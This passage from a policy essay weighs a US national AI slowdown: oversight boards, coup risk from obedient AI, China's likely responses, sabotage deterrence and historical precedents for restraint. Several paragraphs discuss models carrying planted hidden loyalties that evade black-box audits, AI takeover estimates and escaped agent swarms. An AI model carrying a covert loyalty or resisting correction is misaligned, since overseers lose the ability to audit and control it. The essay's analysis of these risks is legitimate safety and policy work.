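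The law could require training to stop unless the board votes to continue. If the board had five members and needed four votes to continue, any two members could stop a training run, and the project's leaders would have to persuade the doubters. Congress could also limit each party to three seats, as it does on the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, so that neither party could approve a run alone. Congress would have to protect the members from dismissal and pay for safety research separately, so that the research budget didn't depend on building the next model.

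The agency's stated purpose would also affect how a pause was judged. A pause would look like a failure if Congress had told the agency to "acquire" AGI, but the director could report it as a success if the instruction was to keep AI development within a safe limit. However, a Congress willing to write that instruction could impose the same limit on private labs. A Congress that mainly wanted to beat China would probably weaken the provisions for slowing development or leave them out.

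### Does a slowdown need a merger?

The government could get most of the benefits of a merger while keeping the labs separate. A cap on every lab's research compute would prevent any of them from gaining by racing ahead, as long as inspectors could catch cheating. A licensing authority could stop a training run at any company, and the government could impose one security standard on all of them. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend, but Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks.

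Merging the labs would pool their compute, but this is of limited use to a government trying to slow capability research. Pooled compute could help with safety experiments too large for any one lab, but the government could instead make each lab contribute chips to a shared safety programme without merging the companies.

Separate companies also have a reason to examine each other's models and expose each other's failures. In a national project, the inspectors and the people they inspect would ultimately work for the same government. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Partly for that reason, Congress abolished it in 1974 and created a separate regulator.

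The best argument for a merger is that inspectors might not be able to enforce rules on several labs once AI does most of the research. Larsen and Dean think that even strong auditing could miss about 6% of a lab's compute, and at that stage a small amount of hidden compute might produce dangerous progress. A government that couldn't tell whether five companies were following the rules might reasonably prefer one site under its direct control.

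Forethought suggests a compromise in which one closely limited project trains the most capable models and many companies adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This is close to the licensing law a national slowdown would need anyway. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, instead has dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and makes all AI research public. That plan depends on an international deal, because a country that published its research alone would be giving it to China.

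Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very unsure. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. Its conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who shares Greenblatt's estimate of about 45% for a world of racing companies might accept more concentrated power in exchange for better control, if a merger provided it.

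Starting with common rules makes sense, because a government can later merge labs it already regulates, but would find it much harder to break up a national project it had come to depend on. However, a late merger would disrupt the labs' safety teams just when their work was most urgent. The government could reduce this disruption by deciding in advance which data centre and security system a merged project would use, and what failure of the rules would justify creating it.

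## Who would restrain a government that controls the only leading AI project?

Congress, the courts and the voters would still have legal power over such a government. But they rely on officials and soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and AI could replace many of those people. A slowdown adds to this danger if it leaves only the government with the best AI.

### How AI could make a coup easier

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers, some of whom climbed over the fence to get in, voted within three hours to end it. The Constitutional Court later said the vote was possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

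Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to help or at least stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader would need far fewer people if AI systems flew the drones, analysed the intelligence and ran the government offices.

Suppose a plot needs twenty people and each has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI replaces fifteen of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, assuming the AI obeys. Copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the outcome depends heavily on what its developers trained it to do.

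Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. A head of government could openly insist that military and civil service AI obey him personally, perhaps on the grounds that a chain of command needs someone at the top. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a hidden loyalty. Once AI did most AI research, such a model might pass its loyalty on to its successors. Or a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models could use them to plan, hack, persuade people or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

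Successful alignment work could make the two kinds of loyalty more dangerous, because a misaligned model would not reliably help anyone abuse power. The security measures in a slowdown could also create exclusive access to the newest models by keeping them off the market and limiting who knows about them. Marsh warns that under the AI Futures Project's Plan B, leaders could easily claim that they needed exclusive access for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow the country down. If the government had also stopped every other developer, no one else in the country would have comparable AI for exposing propaganda, defending a network or advising Congress.

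### Power over other countries

A government that respected its own citizens' rights could still use AI to dominate foreigners. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. Marsh lists this as one way a race under Plan B might end, with the United States imposing its will on China and the rest of the world.

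A government that spends its lead on safety is less likely to control the only leading project, because rivals catch up. But a government might build a large lead with chip controls, promise to spend it on safety and then decide to keep it. Safeguards at home would do little to prevent that, since Congress and the voters might approve. Other countries' nuclear weapons and AI would be a stronger restraint. Allies could also refuse to supply or repair chipmaking machines, though that would work slowly against a country whose data centres were already full of chips.

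### Could officials use a slowdown to punish a company?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance is a warning. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, 2026).

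Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley. A month later, in Anthropic's other case, the appeals court in Washington accepted that there were grounds to see a risk. If two courts can disagree this much about one company, an official who wants to punish a critic can easily claim that the critic is dangerous. Lin's ruling also came six months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, by which time half of a twelve-month slowdown would be over.

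The AI Futures Project thinks that limits on compute are harder to abuse than limits on risk. A cap on research compute applies to every frontier lab equally. But if the law capped the risk of AI takeover at 1% a month, an assessor could estimate the risk at 0.8% for a lab friendly to the government and 1.2% for a lab that criticizes it. Only the second lab would have to stop, and it would have no way to prove that the assessor was biased.

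A company could still bribe officials to overlook hidden research under a compute cap, but the project thinks this would be easier to catch. Its claim that a government could not use a cap to punish one company more than another is too strong. Requiring every lab to use 70% of its compute for outside customers would hurt a lab with few customers much more than one with millions. Officials could set the percentage to target a particular company, inspect that company more often, or give its competitors exemptions. Congress could make this harder by writing the percentages into law, requiring inspectors to choose sites at random, and making officials publish their reasons for every exemption.

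### What safeguards could Congress build in?

Marsh proposes that a joint select committee of the House and Senate investigate the labs for two years. The committee would include the best-informed members of both houses and could subpoena lab leaders, including for confidential information. It would also have its own AI staff, which matters as much as access to information. After 2001, the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress about a secret warrantless surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, complained in a 2003 letter that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or lawyers.

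If several developers stayed in business, no single official or executive would control all the best models. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this conflicts with reducing takeover risk, because close competitors have less time for safety work. A uniform slowdown eases the conflict, since labs can keep pace with each other without racing. A merger would also end the race, but it would remove the safeguard of having several developers.

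Published rules could state which orders the AI must refuse, such as helping to arrest legislators or to hide a military operation from the officials who must authorise it. Cotra would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. Models could likewise be trained to obey the law rather than a president. But the law is often unclear in a crisis, and government lawyers may have written a memo declaring the order legal. The safest version would let a model refuse to act but not resist being corrected or switched off, much as a soldier may refuse an unlawful order without starting a mutiny.

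The public would also need evidence that the models followed these rules. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who tested a model only from outside rarely discovered a planted loyalty, while checks of its training data did better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and found that audits' success varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Auditors would therefore need the training data and records as well as the finished model, and they might still miss something.

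It also matters who employs the inspectors. Karpf argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what a lab's own staff earn will end up applying for jobs at the lab. This is a good reason for the government to pay inspectors itself and give them legal powers. But inspectors who answer only to the president can't restrain the president, so some of them should work for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office's auditors already do.

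Wide access would let more people use AI to check on the government. Cotra suggests that companies should have to sell any model they use internally. During a slowdown, however, that would let Chinese labs distil the newest models. A narrower rule could give the newest models to congressional staff, courts, state governments and a few outside researchers, while the public got older ones.

Finally, the law could end the government's powers on a fixed date unless Congress voted to renew them. Such a deadline is easy to write into a bill but hard to rely on, because Congress can keep extending it. In 2001, Congress put a four-year limit on the Patriot Act's power to collect business records, but it kept extending the power, apart from short lapses, until 2020.

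### Which of these would survive an emergency?

An emergency could be a Chinese attack, a stolen model or a swarm of AI agents that has escaped human control. Any of these would give a president good reasons to demand secrecy and speed, and a dishonest president could use the same reasons as a pretext.

| Safeguard | Would it survive? | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional access | Partly; officials could limit briefings | The committee's own inspectors at the labs |
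| Several developers | Probably, unless the government seized them | A ban on moving chips or models between labs without a vote of Congress |
| Rules trained into the AI | Until someone retrained it | Approval from several bodies for any change |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Only if auditors kept their access | A rule that new models stay out of military use until auditors finish |
| Wide access | Probably not for the newest models | Copies that Congress and the courts run on their own computers |
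| An end date | Yes, but Congress might extend it | A shorter term and a supermajority for renewal |

In June 2026 the White House took two of Anthropic's models off the market for some weeks, which showed how quickly access can disappear. Separate developers would be harder to get rid of, because the government would have to take over buildings, staff and data centres in public, and the owners could go to court. An order to stop training would leave the labs with their existing models and people. The law could therefore let a president halt every training run in the country at once without letting the president give one lab's chips or models to another.

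Retraining a model to drop its rules would also take time and skilled people, some of whom might object. That protection would weaken as AI took over training new models, so Congress would have to set up a system of approvals before that happened.

### Would unregulated companies be any safer?

Companies can concentrate power too. The leading American labs are within a few months of each other, but Cotra warns that automated research could turn those months into a very large gap in ability. The leading company might then have AI that no one else could defend against. Police and soldiers would depend on its models for protection, or the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons. Sam Altman has listed one company dominating all its rivals as one of three possible endgames, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including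 one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

Public control of the companies is currently weak. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that September's voluntary accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority power to impose sanctions. Marsh considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and thinks much of the danger comes from lab leaders acting in secret. A slowdown with inspectors inside the labs would make such secrecy much harder.

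Power could also shift without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future in which voters elect whoever offers them the most generous benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, whether the state or private shareholders owned the AI. A one-year slowdown would only postpone this, but it would give Congress time to pass, for example, a law keeping human officers in charge of military units.

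In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the blogger nonplus estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader contribute less, about 8 percentage points, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. These figures are largely gut estimates, but the reasoning is plausible because a president, unlike a company leader, already has an army.

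In nonplus's estimate, the two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. A badly designed slowdown could make the first more likely by using up the whole lead, and the second more likely by bringing the president and the labs too close together.

These risks have to be weighed against takeover by AI itself, which Greenblatt puts at about 45% if companies race. Suppose a slowdown cuts that to 35%, and that nonplus's 23% estimate for extreme concentration of power applies to a race in which AI doesn't take over. The chance of avoiding both outcomes in a race is then 0.55 × 0.77, or about 42%. The slowdown does better unless it raises the risk of extreme concentration from 23% to more than about 35%, because 0.65 × 0.65 is also about 42%.

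For someone who thinks the takeover risk is only 10% and that a slowdown would cut it to 8%, the limit is just under 25%, so even a small increase in the danger of a power grab would outweigh the benefit. This assumes the two outcomes are equally bad. Anyone who thinks permanent rule by a few people is less terrible than an AI takeover should accept a higher limit. A compute cap that left several labs in business, with inspectors who also reported to Congress, would probably keep the danger of a power grab below 35%, but a secret project under the president's sole control might not.

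## How would China respond, and how would the slowdown end?

China would probably continue as before at first, but it could also slow down, speed up, steal more or threaten force. Its choice would largely determine how long an American slowdown could last, and would also affect how the slowdown ended. Critics doubt that a slowdown could end well without a deal.

The table returns to the earlier example, in which the United States leads by six months and half of China's progress comes from copying.

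| Chinese response | Length of a full American pause |
|---|---|
| Halves the pace of its own research | 24 months |
| Continues as before | 12 months |
| Speeds up its own research by half | 8 months |
| Steals the best American model | Ends with the theft |

Under Parrack's square-root rule, a Chinese lab would need 2.25 times as much compute to speed up by 50%. The Chinese government could provide that fairly quickly by pooling several companies' chips.

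### What China said and did in 2026

Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI well. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported his remarks and the views of several Chinese experts, who argued that the American labs and the officials who refused to slow them down shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

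The article is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what China's leaders believe, because a state newspaper chooses which experts to quote. But the suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Xi Jinping has shown some interest in safety. During his visit to Washington in late September, he called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

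Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement covers only military uses of AI, and neither country promised to develop AI more slowly.

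China's economic strategy suggests that it would continue as before. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China on wide adoption and putting AI into physical systems. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, since they would worry more about being a year or two behind if they did. A government with that view would have little reason to change course, or to pause too, when American labs paused.

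An American pause could tempt Beijing to speed up. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be, and a pause would make catching up easier. China could also steal more from American labs, especially if they kept their newest models off the market.

### Why a slowdown can look like a threat

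An American slowdown that kept a lead could look to Beijing like preparation for dominance. American labs would stop just short of the most powerful systems and learn to control them, while chip controls held China back. The United States could then resume development. Alignment research would make American AI safer for Americans, but could also make it reliable enough for the American armed forces to use against China.

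*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the claim that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. Disempowerment here would mean that the Communist Party lost power or China was no longer a great power. The danger depends on how far China's AI lags behind America's, so China would probably be safe if the gap stayed small.

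By that reasoning, China would have less reason to use force if the slowdown let it catch up, and more if the United States kept its lead and then went back to developing AI as fast as it could. Chinese leaders would have trouble telling which of these the US government planned. American officials might not know either, and a new president could change the plan.

A president would also have to convince Americans that superintelligence was near and dangerous, and Chinese officials would hear that argument too. The newsletter Import AI summarises a RAND paper as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Making the case for a slowdown could therefore increase the risk of war, unless the president also made China a credible offer.

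### Could threats of sabotage restrain both countries?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

One argument is that an AI race endangers every state. If one country loses control of its AI, everyone may suffer, and if it keeps control, it may dominate the others. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every country expects this, none gains by racing, so they all hold back without needing mutual trust or a treaty.

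Fear of sabotage might stop China from racing ahead while American labs paused, which could help a national slowdown. But the United States would face the same threat if it resumed development while ahead.

Barnett and Scher doubt that such deterrence would be stable. It works only if countries can see and disrupt each other's projects. Both are probably possible while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in, which conflicts with a government's effort to reach SL5, the top security level.

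A country would also have trouble deciding when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but IAPS notes that superintelligence has no discrete threshold. A country might strike too early because it mistook an ordinary training run for the final step, or wait until sabotage no longer worked. Sabotage might not achieve much even if well timed, because the victim could keep copies of its models and methods elsewhere and rebuild. A country that lost tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips might also retaliate with conventional weapons.

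The theory is more convincing as a warning than as a plan. It gives good reason to expect China to act against an American bid for dominance, but it doesn't explain how either government could end the sabotage once it has begun.

### Sabotaging Chinese projects to lengthen the lead

In the harsher form of a national slowdown, the United States also sabotages Chinese AI projects to make its lead last longer. This form is Plan B in both the AI Futures Project's early scheme and *AI 2040*.

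Marsh, writing on the project's blog, says that sabotage gains much less time than a deal and "plausibly leads to WW3", but gives no probability. Most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with the post. Marsh also thinks the risk of China escalating to war may be almost as high without sabotage if companies simply race.

In the Plan B branch of *AI 2040*, the president takes control of all American AI development, and the sabotage escalates from cyberattacks to physical strikes. By 2031, analysts expect China to reach superintelligence within the year, and the president is left to choose between war and handing control to American AI. The project would advise the president to reject both and look for a better plan.

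Even without a war, retaliation could cancel much of the benefit of sabotage. Suppose that three months into the 12-month pause, sabotage halves China's pace. The nine months that China still needed to catch up become 18, so the pause lasts 21 months. If China retaliates and American labs lose half their compute, and the square-root rule also applies to safety research, that research slows to 71% of its former speed. The labs then get about 16 months' worth of safety work (3 + 18 × 0.71) instead of 21, losing more than half of the nine months gained by sabotage.

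China could probably respond by attacking American data centres. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months. The United States also has far more chips to lose than China does.

Beijing has reason to take the possibility of sabotage seriously. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Goldstein presumes the targets were China and Iran. The report would make an American promise not to attack Chinese AI labs harder to believe, though it isn't evidence that such attacks have happened.

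### Handing over to trusted AI, or imposing terms

A country that slows down without a deal eventually uses up its lead, and its government then needs another way to keep it safe. One option is a handoff to AI that people have judged trustworthy. This requires labs to solve alignment before the lead runs out, and to know that they have solved it. Marsh expects a handoff during a race to lead to AI takeover. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would be more hopeful.

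Even a successful handoff would leave the conflict with China unresolved. The American AI would still have to compete with China, dominate it or bargain with it. The AI might do any of these better than human officials, but Beijing would have no reason to trust a system built to serve its rival.

Another option is for the United States to use its lead to impose terms, such as a ban on Chinese frontier training. To do so, it would need an advantage that worked despite China's nuclear weapons. A LessWrong post, *pause at least after unipolarity* (2026), argues that the United States would have struggled to stop China by force even in 2000, when its military lead was much larger, because China already had nuclear weapons and Russia might have reacted with its own. The post predicts that a stronger and more stable military supremacy will arrive within our lifetimes, and proposes that whoever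 gains it pause AI development then.

If the United States spends its lead on safety, it can't also use that lead for coercion. To gain a coercive advantage, it would probably have to speed up at the most dangerous stage, and the advantage might not last. RAND argues that countries that adopt advanced AI later but manage its risks better could overtake an early winner that suffers heavy disruption.

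### Striking a deal late

A late deal would require both governments to want one and be able to check that the other was complying. Marsh expects this to be harder after years of racing, when the stakes are higher and reliable information is scarcer. Goldstein doubts that China would join a pause, and thinks it is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to reduce America's advantage.

The United States would also have less to offer after the 12-month pause. At the start of the slowdown, it could promise not to use its six-month lead, but by the end that lead would be gone. It could still offer to relax chip controls. But China might find a deal between equals easier to accept, because the deal would no longer keep the United States ahead.

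Experts disagree about how hard a deal would be to verify. Anthropic, quoted by Goldstein, says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing their interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

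If one secret project got all the chips in the undeclared 1%, the square-root rule implies that it would work about a quarter as fast as a leading American company did at full speed with 15–20% of the world's compute. Inspectors could tolerate this for a year or two, but in four years the project would make about as much progress as that company made in one, and better methods would shorten that time.

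A government could use the slowdown to prepare for an international agreement. Marsh suggests a registry of AI chips, as well as equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. The first agreement could be limited to sharing information about AI progress and checking each other's large data centres. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification and joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. The Center for American Progress (2026) also urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the pace of AI development.

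A deal could still collapse. Kokotajlo warns that after several years both countries might have 10 to 100 times as much compute for a new race (the "dry tinder"). He therefore proposes that they destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers that arrangement fragile, because presidents change and a few days of hesitation could be fatal. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories.

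### Resuming the race

If none of this works, the labs will probably start racing again, since that requires no agreement and no proof that the AI is safe. The slowdown could still have been worthwhile. Labs would have better ways to detect misalignment, and China could use whatever safety research they had published. But the Chinese labs would have caught up, and neither side could stop to deal with a serious problem without falling behind.

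Critics therefore think that without a deal, a national slowdown ends badly, with people dependent on AI they may not be able to check, one nuclear power trying to dominate another, or both countries in a closer race. That conclusion is too strong if a year or two of work would solve alignment, because a handoff to AI or a resumed race would then be much less dangerous. If the work would take longer, the slowdown is mainly a chance to negotiate. Washington could offer from the first day to extend its pause for as long as China verifiably matched it.

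## Have leading states ever held back a technology in which they were ahead?

Leading states have held back several times, but mostly from weapons they could do without or could soon rebuild. None has done quite what a national slowdown requires, which is to delay a technology it badly wants, without a treaty, while a close rival keeps developing it. Six cases are close enough to compare, although in two of them the leading state never held back.

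### Britain let France build the first ironclad

In the mid-nineteenth century Britain had the world's largest navy, so it had the most to lose when a new kind of warship made older ones obsolete. It tended to let other countries introduce new types and then build more and better ones itself. The best-known example is the ironclad, a steam warship with iron armour. The naval historian Andrew Lambert argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Britain deliberately let France go first because British industry could outbuild France whenever it had to. By the time France ordered the *Gloire* in March 1858, Britain had its own design for an ironclad, but it didn't want a new arms race.

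France had almost as many wooden steam battleships as Britain, so Britain's real lead was in shipbuilding. France finished the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, in August 1860. Britain ordered HMS *Warrior* in response in May 1859 and finished it in October 1861. Each ship took about 29 months to build, so Britain's later start left it without an ocean-going ironclad for 14 months after France had one.

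British ministers could safely wait partly because they knew what France was doing. Their sources in France supplied detailed drawings of the new ships, which the French did not try to hide because they wanted to impress Britain rather than surprise it. In February 1861 Britain's naval attaché in Paris confirmed that France had ordered ten more ironclads, and the admirals demanded an immediate response. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, went on testing guns and armour until May, then began converting five half-built wooden battleships. The first was ready in 1863, two years before any of the ten French ships. By 1864 British superiority was beyond dispute, and Napoleon III had given up the race.

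Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, is more critical. Early in 1861 the admirals feared that France might command the Channel by the following spring. The royal dockyards were full, and *Warrior* cost about a third more per ton than the estimate. Its bow and stern had no armour, and the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". So Britain probably ran a real risk for a year or two. It was also lucky that France had less money and, according to Lambert, wanted influence over British policy rather than a war.

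Britain later moved first instead. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all existing battleships less valuable, including Britain's own. A new race with Germany began that year, but by 1914 Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Britain kept its lead both when it went second and when it went first, which suggests that its shipyards mattered more than its timing.

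### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. President Truman offered to give up this monopoly by treaty but kept building bombs in the meantime. In June 1946 his representative Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The plan included automatic punishment for violations (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The United States would eliminate its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Just over two weeks after Baruch presented the plan, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll.

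The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should move first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Soviet Union wanted to abolish atomic weapons before setting up an international control authority, because the Americans could otherwise use their monopoly to coerce everyone else. The United States would reduce its arsenal only in stages, after each new stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the American plan on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan was "a dead letter", according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

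A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had begun in August 1945 a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Washington also misjudged how long its lead would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. A government that had planned to use its monopoly until then would have lost it almost four years earlier than expected.

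### The hydrogen bomb that advisers wanted to forgo

The Soviet test made Washington consider the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman one such bomb could "obliterate an area of 100 or more square miles". The Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and all eight who attended opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb.

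In the General Advisory Committee's report (1949), the majority hoped that the United States could set an example by not developing the hydrogen bomb, and so put "some limitations on the totality of war". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further and called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world that it was wrong to begin developing one. The advisers accepted that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb anyway, but thought America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

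Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a fully developed hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. The dates partly support him. American scientists took 33 months to go from Truman's order to their first test. If they had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken as long, they would have had the weapon in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. During those six months, the United States would still have had far more atomic bombs.

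So waiting might have been safe, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and carried on either way. His judgement can't be tested, because Truman never tried a halt.

### Three years without nuclear tests

The moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 is the closest of the six to a pause. President Eisenhower had wanted one for years, partly because of America's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954, according to documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. *The Test Ban Challenge*, from the same institute, shows that officials also worried about radioactive fallout and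 hoped to limit Soviet progress. Eisenhower had a reason to freeze the competition soon, because, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a panel of outside experts had told him in 1957 that the US strategic position would be strongest over the next two to three years.

Before the US government agreed to stop nuclear testing, it studied the likely effects. The Ad Hoc Working Group (1958) gave the White House a report on whether the Soviet Union could hide underground tests, with a CIA appendix on how a halt that September would affect Soviet weapons. A government planning an AI slowdown would need to answer similar questions about Chinese labs.

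The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons by early November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. The halt lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began a long series of tests, which included the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared for months while its diplomats were still negotiating.

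On 8 August, more than three weeks before the Soviet tests, President Kennedy's White House had asked for a standby plan to resume testing, according to the list of documents in the State Department's *August 1961*. Kennedy ordered new tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* recounts his complaint that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". But the first American test was small and underground, and the large American series in the Pacific didn't begin until April 1962.

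The experience made American officials wary of informal promises. In October 1961 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to oppose another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*. Two years later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, where they were hardest to detect.

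### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, keeping only research on defence, and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the decision followed a review by the National Security Council and did not depend on what any other country did, although the United States later signed an international ban in 1972. The first announcement didn't mention toxins, the poisons that living things produce, so Nixon extended his ban to them three months later.

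Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, so the common explanation that Nixon gave them up because they were useless is only partly right. The United States could give them up because it had nuclear weapons, but American planners may have feared that poor countries would adopt biological weapons as a cheap substitute. Nixon's decision was partly a misleading signal that they weren't worth having. He was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

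The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 ban, then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspectors who could have corrected either side's mistake.

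The United States still kept to its decision. If the Soviet Union had used these weapons, the United States could have responded with nuclear ones, so Soviet cheating never forced it to rebuild its own programme.

### A pledge not to blow up satellites

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). It had no clear lead in these weapons, since China, Russia and India had also destroyed satellites. But it had more satellites than any other country, and such tests endanger them. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that a Chinese test in 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, of which over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. A Russian test in November 2021 forced the crew of the International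 Space Station to take shelter, according to Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing*.

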